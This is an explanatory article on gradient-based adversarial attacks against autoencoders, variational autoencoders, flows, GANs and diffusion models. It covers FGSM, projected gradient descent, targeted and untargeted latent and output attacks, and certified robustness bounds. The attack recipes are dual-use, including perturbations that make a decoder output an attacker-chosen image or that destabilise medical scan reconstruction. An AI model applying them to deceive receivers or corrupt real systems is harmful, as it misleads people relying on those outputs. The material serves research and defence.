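# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on autoencoders and generative models

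## What gradient attacks, autoencoders and generative models are

A gradient-based adversarial attack computes a small change to a machine-learning model's input so that the model produces a wrong output. The change, called a perturbation, is often barely visible to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, misclassify images almost identical to ones they get right. Researchers then developed the method on these classifiers and later applied it to autoencoders, which compress an input and rebuild it, and to generative models, which produce new images, sound or text.

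Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, knew of no earlier attack on an autoencoder. Working at about the same time, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) described a motive for such an attack in *Adversarial examples for generative models*. In their example, two people save bandwidth by sending each other only the compressed codes from a shared autoencoder. An attacker who gets the sender to pass on a doctored kitten photo can make the receiver see a quite different picture, such as a request for money.

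### Gradients with respect to the input

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, the weights θ. The loss J is a number that measures how far the network's output falls short of what the trainer wanted. Training computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights, which is how much J would change if each weight moved a little, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers J.

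An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the cost J with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. For an image, this gradient has one entry per pixel value. An entry of +5 means that raising that value by 0.01 raises the cost by about 0.05. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in ordinary training, also computes this gradient efficiently.

Computing the gradient directly requires access to the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has complete access to the architecture and weights, and black-box when the attacker can only observe outputs. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, or one as different as possible from the original, while a targeted attack aims for a specific output the attacker has chosen.

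The perturbation δ has to stay small, and its size is measured by a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two can differ widely for the same perturbation. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 4.4, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the pixel scale.

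### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here y is the target for the input x, which for a classifier is the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. The formula comes from treating J as linear near x. Adding δ to x then changes J by the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for value i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when each δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ.

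The loss rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, or εmn for n entries of average size m. Goodfellow and colleagues mainly emphasise n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the loss can rise by about 0.8 for a 784-pixel handwritten digit and by about 197 for the colour image above, although no value in either image changes by more than 0.01.

In their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an attack with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the digits and a deeper network 89.4%. They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and contradicted it. An image and its perturbed version usually lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the function bent more along the attack direction than along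 a random one. The attack still works, but its linear estimate is reliable only close to x.

Hence the case for many small steps. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes the repeated attack as following the curved loss in short straight pieces, which causes errors with a smaller total perturbation than one long step. The standard form is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

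xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a step of size α, usually smaller than ε.
3. Apply the projection Π, which returns the result to the nearest point within the budget. For an L∞ budget this means clipping each value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. For an L2 budget it means shrinking an overlong perturbation to length ε.
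4. Clip to valid pixel values and repeat from step 2.

A single step from x with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method. With an L2 budget, the attacker usually replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its L2 norm. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the Fast Gradient L2 method. A targeted attack uses a cost that measures the distance from the chosen target, and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

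To test how close this procedure comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated maxima with higher loss. They also measured only the cross-entropy loss of classifiers, so the finding may not apply to the loss functions of generative models. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that no damaging perturbation exists, because some defences only hide the useful gradients. Wiyatno and colleagues list several that were broken for this reason soon after publication.

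Neither formula depends on class labels. In both, y is a constant in J, and Goodfellow and colleagues define it as the targets "for machine learning tasks that have targets". An attacker needs only a number to raise or lower, called the attack objective, and an unbroken chain of derivatives from that number back to the input. If J is the squared difference between a photo and an autoencoder's copy of it, the same program runs unchanged, with the photo in place of the label. Much of the later literature is about choosing the attack objective well.

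### The Jacobian and its singular values

A gradient describes how a single number changes with the input. An image autoencoder outputs as many numbers as there are in an image, and each has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j.

A toy model with inputs a and b and outputs 2a + 2b and a − b has a Jacobian with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). Raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 0.2. Both perturbations have an L2 norm of about 0.14, but the first moves the output twice as far. The ratios of output movement to input movement, about 2.83 and 1.41, are the singular values of the Jacobian. They are the largest and smallest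 factors by which the model stretches a perturbation, and every other direction gives a factor between them.

For a small perturbation, the output can move at most the Jacobian's largest singular value times the perturbation's L2 norm. When an encoder feeds a decoder, their Jacobians multiply, so strong stretching in the encoder can affect the final image even if the decoder does little stretching itself.

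### The models and their training costs

In a plain autoencoder, an encoder turns an input image x into a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and a decoder turns z back into an image x̂. Tabacof and colleagues used a variational autoencoder that represents each 784-pixel MNIST digit with 20 latent numbers. Training usually minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared L2 distance between input and output. Every step from x to x̂ is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients for damage measured at either the latent code or the final image.

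The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaces the single code by a probability distribution. For each input the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent number. Together they define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x), from which the model draws a code. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

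ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction quality as the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, over codes drawn from q. The second term penalizes q for differing from a fixed prior p(z), normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q − log p over draws from q. The divergence is never negative, equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, and generally changes if they swap places. The ELBO is called a lower bound because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the input under the model, which usually takes too much computation to calculate.

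The KL divergence between Gaussians has a simple form. Against the standard normal prior, each latent number contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is 0 at μ = 0, σ = 1 and 4.5 at μ = 3, σ = 1. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same σ and means a distance d apart is d²/(2σ²). Shifting the mean by 1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 when σ is 1 and 50 when σ is 0.1, which matters when an attacker uses the KL divergence to compare latent codes.

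Kingma and Welling used reparameterisation so that derivatives can pass through the random draw of z. They draw noise n from a standard Gaussian and compute z = μ + σn, which treats the noise as an extra input and makes z a differentiable function of μ and σ. They did this to train the model, but an attacker can also use it to compute gradients from the output back through z to the pixels. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) states that the method requires continuous latent variables and a differentiable encoder and decoder.

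A flow model dispenses with compression. It sends x through a chain of invertible steps to a code z = f(x) of the same size, and running the chain backwards turns Gaussian noise into an image. Because no information disappears on the way, the model can compute the probability density of an input exactly, a property that Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, contrasts with generative adversarial networks, which have no explicit density. The training cost is the negative log-likelihood:

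−log p(x) = −log p(z) − log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The determinant det(∂f/∂x) corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes volume around x, and its absolute value is the product of the Jacobian's singular values. Invertibility alone does not protect a flow from attack, because a flow whose Jacobian has singular values 100 and 0.01 preserves volume but still magnifies some small perturbations a hundredfold.

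In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the word "adversarial" refers to the way of training and has nothing to do with perturbed inputs. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training plays the two against each other, in the form that *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) writes out:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

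Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this value and the generator's weights to lower it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in the ideal end state, generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D outputs one half everywhere. A basic GAN takes no image as input, so an attacker can perturb only the noise. GANs that edit pictures do take an image, as does the VAE-GAN, which adds a discriminator to the training of a variational autoencoder and is one of the models Kos and colleagues attacked.

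Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained theirs by taking a clean image x₀, picking a random time t between 1 and 1,000, and mixing in Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

As t grows, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0; on their schedule, the weight on the image is about 0.006 by the last step. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction, ‖n − n̂(xₜ, t)‖², averaged over images, times and noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary regression, with a known answer because the trainer added the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, each time removing part of the predicted noise and, except at the last step,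 adding a little fresh noise. Following gradients through all those steps takes a lot of computation, whereas the denoising loss at one random t takes a single pass. This makes the loss an attractive target for an attacker, although it measures the quality of one prediction and does not directly measure the quality of the finished picture.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reduced the computation needed for diffusion by running it in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. A latent diffusion model has an encoder that compresses the image, a denoiser that works on the latent code, and a decoder that turns the denoised code into pixels. When a user asks such a model to edit a photo, the photo passes through the encoder first, so a perturbation can disrupt either the encoder or the denoiser.

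Most language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and are trained to maximise the probability of each token given those before it. This objective is differentiable, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Why these models are harder to attack and to score

A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, so an attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes it, and a researcher can count how often it changes. Tabacof and colleagues point out that attacks on autoencoders lack such a clear test of success, because the attacker is trying to alter a whole output image and no threshold defines how much alteration is enough.

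They also found autoencoders much harder to mislead than classifiers, and attributed part of the gap to the classifier's last layer, which converts raw scores into probabilities. With two classes, moving the score for the wrong class from −2 to +2 raises its probability from 12% to 88%, so a steady change to the input produces a sudden change in the answer. The pixels of a reconstruction have no comparable tipping point as one picture changes into another.

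Attacks on generative models are also hard to score because these models have no single correct output. Lu gives the example of a picture of a horse, for which many different images would be acceptable. Similarly, an attack may change how a model edits a photo without making the result worse. Pixel distance is a poor measure here because shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel changes many values but hardly alters what a viewer sees. Models that draw random noise also return different outputs for the same input, so some of the difference after an attack would have appeared without it. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as visual inspection. Kos and colleagues used a classifier trained on the latent codes, but it can be wrong about codes unlike those in its training data.

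## How a training cost becomes an attack objective

A classifier's training cost compares the model's output with a label, and the label stays fixed while an attacker changes the picture. An autoencoder's training cost compares the output with the input itself, so a perturbation changes both sides of the comparison. Write R(x) for the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The training cost at the perturbed input is then

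‖(x + δ) − R(x + δ)‖²

An attacker who applies the classifier method unchanged to an autoencoder uses gradient ascent to find an input with a high reconstruction error. The error may be high because the output changed, or only because the input moved away from an output that stayed the same.

### A linear autoencoder worked through

Suppose an autoencoder has two pixel values as input and one latent number. The encoder computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the decoder returns (0.6z, 0.8z). Every output lies on the line through the origin in the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstruction R(x) is the point on that line nearest to x.

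For x = (1, 1), the code is 1.4 and the output is (0.84, 1.12). The difference between input and output is (0.16, −0.12), so the squared error is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04.

The gradient of the training cost is 2(I − K)ᵀ(x − R(x)), where I is the identity matrix and K is the Jacobian of R. Here x − R(x) is perpendicular to the line, so the gradient is twice that difference, (0.32, −0.24). Its length is 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 up the gradient adds (0.08, −0.06) and gives x′ = (1.08, 0.94). The new code is 0.648 + 0.752 = 1.4, as before, so the output is still (0.84, 1.12). The squared error has risen to 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

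A step of the same length along u gives (1.06, 1.08) instead. The code rises to 1.5 and the output moves by 0.1, to (0.90, 1.20). The difference between input and output is still (0.16, −0.12), so the training cost stays at 0.04.

The perturbation chosen to raise the training cost therefore more than doubled it without changing the output, while the perturbation that moved the output as far as this model allows did not change the cost. Real autoencoders are nonlinear, so a step that raises the training cost will usually move the output somewhat, but the gradient formula still shows where the difficulty comes from. The term I is the contribution of the input's own movement, and K is that of the output's. An encoder that compresses 784 pixels to 20 numbers leaves at least 764 independent directions around x in which a small perturbation does not move the output, and in those directions only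 I remains.

The same gap exists for a variational autoencoder, whose literal training cost is the negative ELBO at x + δ. Raising this cost produces an input that the model scores as unlikely, which is why some researchers use it to detect anomalies. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) plots a version of the cost for face images perturbed to change their latent code. The perturbed faces always scored higher than the real ones. Changing the output can therefore raise the training cost as a side effect, but the experiment did not test whether raising the cost changes the output, and in the linear example it does not.

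### What the error is measured against

An attacker can avoid the problem by keeping the reference fixed at either the original input x or the original reconstruction R(x). The table gives the resulting objectives for the linear example.

| Reference | Objective | No perturbation | Step up the training-cost gradient | Step along u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input | ‖(x + δ) − R(x + δ)‖² | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
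| Original input | ‖x − R(x + δ)‖² | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Original reconstruction | ‖R(x) − R(x + δ)‖² | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy picture, and its training cost already compares the output with the clean original, as Tabacof and colleagues note. Replacing the noise with δ turns that cost into an objective for attacking the output, with no further change.

In the table, the objectives with a fixed reference differ only by a constant 0.04, so they lead to the same perturbation. This is special to the example. Write e = x − R(x) for the error before the attack and m = R(x + δ) − R(x) for the movement of the output. Then

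‖x − R(x + δ)‖² = ‖e‖² − 2e·m + ‖m‖²

The middle term is zero when the output moves at right angles to the existing error, as it does for a projection, but otherwise it matters. For example, if an autoencoder blurs a photo and a perturbation makes the output sharper, the attack has reduced the error relative to the original photo, even though it counts as damage when measured against the original blurry reconstruction.

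Papers do not always distinguish between these references. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) introduced the "maximum damage attack". The text describes the attack as maximising the distance between the reconstruction and the original datapoint, but the formula subtracts the original reconstruction. Readers comparing results therefore need to check each paper's formula.

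### Untargeted attacks on the output and on the latent code

With the original reconstruction as the reference, the untargeted output attack is

maximise Δ(R(x + δ), R(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where Δ is any measure of distance. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, used L2 distance, cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. They tried several because no single one works best on every model.

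Networks that reconstruct medical scans fit the same formula. The scanner records incomplete measurements y = Ax of an image x, where the matrix A describes the scanner, and a network f turns y back into an image. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) look for a small change r to the image that makes f(y + Ar) very different from f(y). *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) writes their objective with the true image x as the reference, and objects that a perturbation added to the image must pass through A before it reaches the network. Suppose the scanner records one pixel value at a hundredth of its strength, and the network correctly multiplies it by 100. Changing the pixel by 0.001 changes the reconstruction by 0.001, but changing the measurement by 0.001 changes it by 0.1. An attack that only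 perturbs the image would miss this weakness. Antun and colleagues do allow perturbations of y, and used them on one of their six networks.

The untargeted latent attack compares codes instead of outputs:

maximise Δ(enc(x + δ), enc(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For a variational autoencoder, Kuzina and colleagues take Δ to be the squared distance between the encoder's means μ(x) and μ(x + δ). They approximate μ(x + δ) as μ(x) + Mδ, where M is the Jacobian of μ at x, so the objective becomes ‖Mδ‖². M does not depend on δ, so the attacker computes it once per image. The best perturbation under an L2 budget is then the direction that M stretches most, scaled to the full budget. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) similarly finds the best small perturbation along an eigendirection of the encoder's local metric tensor, a matrix that converts small movements of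 the input into distances between codes. Both results hold only for perturbations small enough that the encoder is nearly linear over them.

In the linear example, the latent attack and the output attack agree because the decoder preserves distances. They differ when the decoder stretches distances unevenly. Suppose the encoder multiplies two input values by 3 and 1 to get two latent numbers, and the decoder multiplies those by 0.1 and 2. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the latent attack changes only the first input value, which moves the code by 0.3 and the output by 0.03. The output attack changes only the second, which moves the code by 0.1 and the output by 0.2.

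The output attack measures the right thing, but its gradient has to travel back through the decoder as well as the encoder. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that layers with singular values near zero can shrink this gradient until the attack stalls. They multiply the two distances together:

maximise Δ(enc(x + δ), enc(x)) · Δ(R(x + δ), R(x))

By the product rule, the objective's gradient is the latent distance times the output gradient, plus the output distance times the latent gradient. If the codes are 5 apart and the outputs 2 apart, the attacker follows 5 times the output gradient plus 2 times the latent gradient. When the output gradient fades in the decoder, the latent gradient still gives a direction. The full method, GRILL, replaces the latent distance with the sum of the distances at all intermediate layers, in case the gradient fades inside the encoder. This doesn't help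 if the output has not moved at all, because the second term is then multiplied by zero.

### Steering towards a chosen target

A targeted attack replaces the original's code or output by that of a target image xₜ, and minimises the distance instead of maximising it. The targeted latent attack, in the form that Tabacof and colleagues introduced, is

minimise Δ(enc(x + δ), enc(xₜ)) + λ‖δ‖

with every pixel of x + δ kept in the valid range. The constant λ sets the price of a larger perturbation. For plain autoencoders they used the L2 distance between codes, and for variational ones the KL divergence between the two code distributions, which worked better. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, added the targeted output attack, which minimises the L2 distance between R(x + δ) and xₜ plus the same penalty.

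The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For one-dimensional Gaussians with means a distance g apart, the divergence of the one with standard deviation σ₁ from the one with standard deviation σ₂ is log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + g²)/(2σ₂²) − ½. Suppose the perturbed image's code has σ = 1, the target's has σ = 0.1, and their means are 1 apart. The divergence of the perturbed code from the target's is about 97, while the divergence in the other order is about 2.3. Kuzina and colleagues average the two orders, which here gives about 50. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, also tried the 2-Wasserstein distance, whose square for these Gaussians is g² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², or 1.81. This distance does not grow without bound as the target's σ shrinks, so an attacker using it has less incentive to match the narrowest latent numbers first.

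Some variational autoencoders have several layers of latent codes, and the attacker must choose which to match. Willetts and colleagues sum the divergences over all layers, which they found more effective than matching only the top or bottom one. On NVAE, a much deeper model, Kuzina and colleagues match only the top few layers, assuming that the lower ones hold fine detail of little use to the attacker. The models differ, so the two approaches do not contradict each other, but neither is a safe default.

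An attacker can also reuse the ELBO. Kos and colleagues leave its KL term alone and re-aim its reconstruction term at the target:

minimise −E[log p(xₜ|z)] + KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ p(z)) + λ‖δ‖

where the average runs over codes z drawn from q(z|x + δ). The KL term pulls the perturbed code towards the centre of the latent space whatever the target is, unlike the divergence in the latent attack, which pulls it towards the target's code. Kos and colleagues aim at the target's reconstruction instead of the target itself, so that the decoder can certainly produce what the attacker wants, while Willetts and colleagues aim at the target image. Both papers print the ELBO with its training sign next to the size penalty. Minimising that expression as printed would drive the output away from the target, so the formula above reverses the sign.

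An attack on the output has to run the decoder at every step. In tests by Kos and colleagues, this made the ELBO attack about three times slower on MNIST than the latent attack, which needs only the encoder.

Their third method turns the problem back into an attack on a classifier:

1. Freeze the autoencoder's weights.
2. Train a small classifier on the latent codes of labelled images, which must cover the target class y and at least one other.
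3. Minimise −log P(y | enc(x + δ)) + λ‖δ‖², or use any other attack on classifiers.

The attacker does not have to pick a target image, but the objective rewards any code that the classifier assigns to y. For example, if a classifier uses only the first of two latent numbers and gives "0" a higher probability as that number grows, the attack can push that number far beyond its value for any real zero and leave the second unchanged. Such a code did not occur in training, so the decoder may not produce a zero from it. Kos and colleagues also tried a latent attack aimed at the average code of a class. This provides a fixed target in the latent space without depending on one image.

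### A penalty or a hard budget

Some of the formulas above limit the perturbation's size to at most ε. Others allow any size but penalize each unit of it by λ, so the final size depends on the image, the model and λ.

Penalties make it hard to compare models. If two autoencoders are attacked with the same λ and one produces a worse reconstruction, it may be the weaker model, or the attacker may have used a larger perturbation on it. For this reason, *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) replaces the usual penalty with a fixed L2 limit. The value of λ is also meaningful only relative to the objective it is weighed against. On MNIST, for example, Kos and colleagues used 0.001 for the classifier attack and 1 for the latent attack.

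Tabacof and colleagues, by contrast, found that a hard limit small enough to hide the perturbation was too restrictive, because the reconstructions stayed visibly different from the target. They also had no clear threshold for success, and so no rule for choosing a single λ. They therefore ran each attack with 100 values of λ from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰ and reported the whole trade-off between input distortion and closeness to the target.

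In a targeted attack, a penalty at least limits the size of the best perturbation δ. The penalized objective at δ must be no higher than at zero perturbation, where it equals the initial distance to the target, Δ₀. Since the distance cannot be negative, λ‖δ‖ ≤ Δ₀, so the length of δ is at most Δ₀/λ. If Δ₀ = 10 and λ = 2, the length is at most 5.

Untargeted distances have no such floor or ceiling. Antun and colleagues use the penalised objective

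maximise ½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

If the model is linear and stretches r by at most a factor s, the objective can reach at most ½(s² − λ)‖r‖² for a perturbation of length ‖r‖. The best perturbation is therefore zero when λ is larger than s² and grows without bound when λ is smaller, so no value of λ gives a perturbation of moderate size. In the linear autoencoder above, where s = 1, a penalty weight of 1.1 gives no perturbation and a weight of 0.9 gives an infinitely large one.

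Kos and colleagues met this problem with their untargeted latent attack, which usually failed to produce a reasonable image. They attributed the failures to the distance between codes being able to grow without limit. In a real network, the stretching often weakens as the perturbation grows, and limits on pixel values also stop the growth. Antun and colleagues ran their search to convergence on two networks, but on a third they stopped it early at several points to get perturbations of increasing size. With early stopping, the number of steps sets the budget, so changing the step size gives different perturbations.

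A hard budget removes the problem, because δ can grow no further than the boundary. The budget can also scale with the signal. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) limits the perturbation to a fixed fraction of the measurement's L2 norm. Some formulas have no limit. The maximum damage formula of Camuto and colleagues has neither a penalty nor a budget, although they capped the norm in their experiments.

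### Why some attacks need a random start

Projected gradient descent can start at the original image, but it cannot make progress from there if the attack maximizes the squared distance from the original reconstruction. At δ = 0 the two reconstructions are identical, so the squared distance is zero, its minimum. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so the attacker has no direction to follow. The fast gradient sign method returns the image unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. If the attacker uses the plain distance instead of its square, the gradient does not exist at that point.

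The untargeted latent attack has the same flaw. A targeted attack normally does not, because the original's code starts some distance from the target's. An attack that measures error against the original input x may avoid it, but if R(x) is the closest image to x that the decoder can produce, as in the linear example, the gradient also vanishes at x.

Researchers met this difficulty earlier in virtual adversarial training, which trains a model to keep its output steady when its input changes slightly. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) shows that the first derivative of the KL divergence from the original output is zero when the perturbation is zero, so it uses the second derivative instead. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) makes the same argument for an encoder that turns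 speech into a vector identifying the speaker.

The remedy is to start with a tiny random perturbation. Near the original image, the squared distance is about ‖Kδ‖², and its gradient is 2KᵀKδ. If K stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and the random perturbation contains equal amounts of both, the gradient contains them in the ratio 9 to 1. If this gradient is rescaled to the length of the original perturbation and used as the new one, the next gradient has a ratio of 81 to 1. Repeating this step, a method called power iteration, soon finds the direction that the model stretches most. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that a single round was enough for good results on several benchmarks, although its goal was to train good classifiers, not to find the worst perturbation.

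Attacks on reconstructions start in the same way. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues draw the initial values from a range far smaller than the budget, and *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) starts its gradient search on a scan-reconstruction network from random values. Kuzina and colleagues ran their untargeted attack six times per image because different starts led to different perturbations. For their simplified objective ‖Mδ‖², the exact solution is unique up to sign unless several directions tie for the greatest stretch. The different perturbations therefore suggest near-ties, or runs that stopped before reaching the best direction.

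### Averaging over the model's randomness

A variational autoencoder draws its code at random, so the same δ gives a different gradient on every pass. An attacker who optimizes δ against a single draw may find a perturbation that works only for that draw. Wiyatno and colleagues classify such random gradients as a form of gradient hiding.

An attacker can avoid the randomness of sampling by using the encoder's mean μ as the code. Kos and colleagues did this in their main tests, and most of their attacks still worked when they sampled as a check. A latent attack based on the KL divergence also needs no samples, because the formula for two Gaussians uses only their means and standard deviations.

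An output attack on the full random model maximises an average:

E[ Δ(dec(μ(x + δ) + σ(x + δ)n), dec(μ(x))) ]

Here n is standard Gaussian noise. Its distribution does not depend on δ, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker draws several values of n, computes the gradient for each while holding n fixed, and steps along the mean gradient. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws give a tenth of the error of one. An attacker can estimate the gradient of a diffusion model's denoising loss in the same way, by drawing random times and noise.

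An attacker can increase the average distance by making outputs noisier as well as by displacing them. If the latent code is a single number and the decoder returns it unchanged, an attack that shifts the mean by a and leaves the code with standard deviation σ gives an average squared distance of a² + σ². Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases this distance as much as shifting the mean by about 0.49, without changing the average output. In the tests by Camuto and colleagues, however, most of the damage came from changes in the mean.

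Averaging gradients while building an attack differs from averaging scores afterwards. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran 128 attacks for each setting and averaged the resulting distortions. This gives a steadier measurement, but it does not produce a single perturbation that has to work across many draws. An attacker can also average over images. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues sum their objective over batches of images to obtain one universal perturbation, which they add to every input.

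## Mathematical results on how much disturbance a variational autoencoder can withstand

Unlike a failed attack, a mathematical bound can show that a model is safe. It gives a size below which no perturbation can move the output beyond a stated limit, whatever method the attacker uses.

### Why a classifier's margin does not carry over

A classifier gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest one. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L such that a perturbation never changes the list of scores by more than L times the perturbation's L2 norm. For classifiers whose constant is known, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a safe radius equal to the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. If L = 1 and the gap is 2, no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 1.41 can change the label.

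A classifier's label stays the same until another class scores higher, so its robustness can be measured by the radius within which the label doesn't change. In a variational autoencoder, as Camuto and colleagues point out, any change to the input changes the output at least slightly, so the equivalent radius is zero. A useful guarantee therefore has to state how far the reconstruction may move and, because the model samples its latent code at random, how often it may move further.

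### r-robustness

Camuto and colleagues proposed a criterion that does this. A model with random output f(x) is r-robust to a perturbation δ if

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ > r)

A variational autoencoder is r-robust to a perturbation of an input x if the reconstruction of the perturbed input is more likely to fall within distance r of a fixed reference than outside it. The reference is the reconstruction that the decoder produces from the encoder's mean μ(x). The margin R(x) is the L2 norm below which every perturbation of x meets this condition.

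Several MNIST tests used r = 4. That distance is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, or to turning 16 white pixels black. The criterion allows almost half of the random draws to land further away than r, although a user can require a higher probability of landing within r.

The encoder's noise makes reconstructions vary even without an attack. If the probability that an undisturbed reconstruction lands within r of the reference is 0.5 or less, the model is not r-robust even to a perturbation of zero, so there is no margin to calculate.

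### The margin bound

For an encoder that outputs independent Gaussians, Camuto and colleagues proved that

R(x) ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖M‖_F

plus terms that vanish for small perturbations. Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the latent numbers, and M is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean. The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard Gaussian falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With a smallest deviation of 0.5, p = 0.9 and a Jacobian norm of 4, the margin is at least 0.5 × 1.28 / 4, or about 0.16.

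The proof first asks how far the code can move safely, and then how large an input perturbation would have to be to move it that far:

1. Call a code safe if it decodes to within r of the reference. Without an attack, the random code is safe with probability 0.9. The perturbation shifts the Gaussian from which the model draws the code, and the proof assumes that its width stays the same.
2. The proof assumes nothing about the decoder, so it takes the worst possible arrangement of safe codes. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests, this is a flat boundary at right angles to the Gaussian's narrowest direction, with all safe codes on one side. For p = 0.9, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, a distance of 0.64.
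3. Shifting the mean by 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where half of the codes are unsafe. After any shorter shift, most are still safe.
4. Near x, the code shifts by about Mδ, whose length is at most ‖M‖_F‖δ‖. With a norm of 4, the input must therefore change by at least 0.64 / 4 = 0.16.

The same argument applies to stricter requirements. If the reconstruction must stay within r with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) becomes Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.8), and the margin in the example falls from 0.16 to about 0.055.

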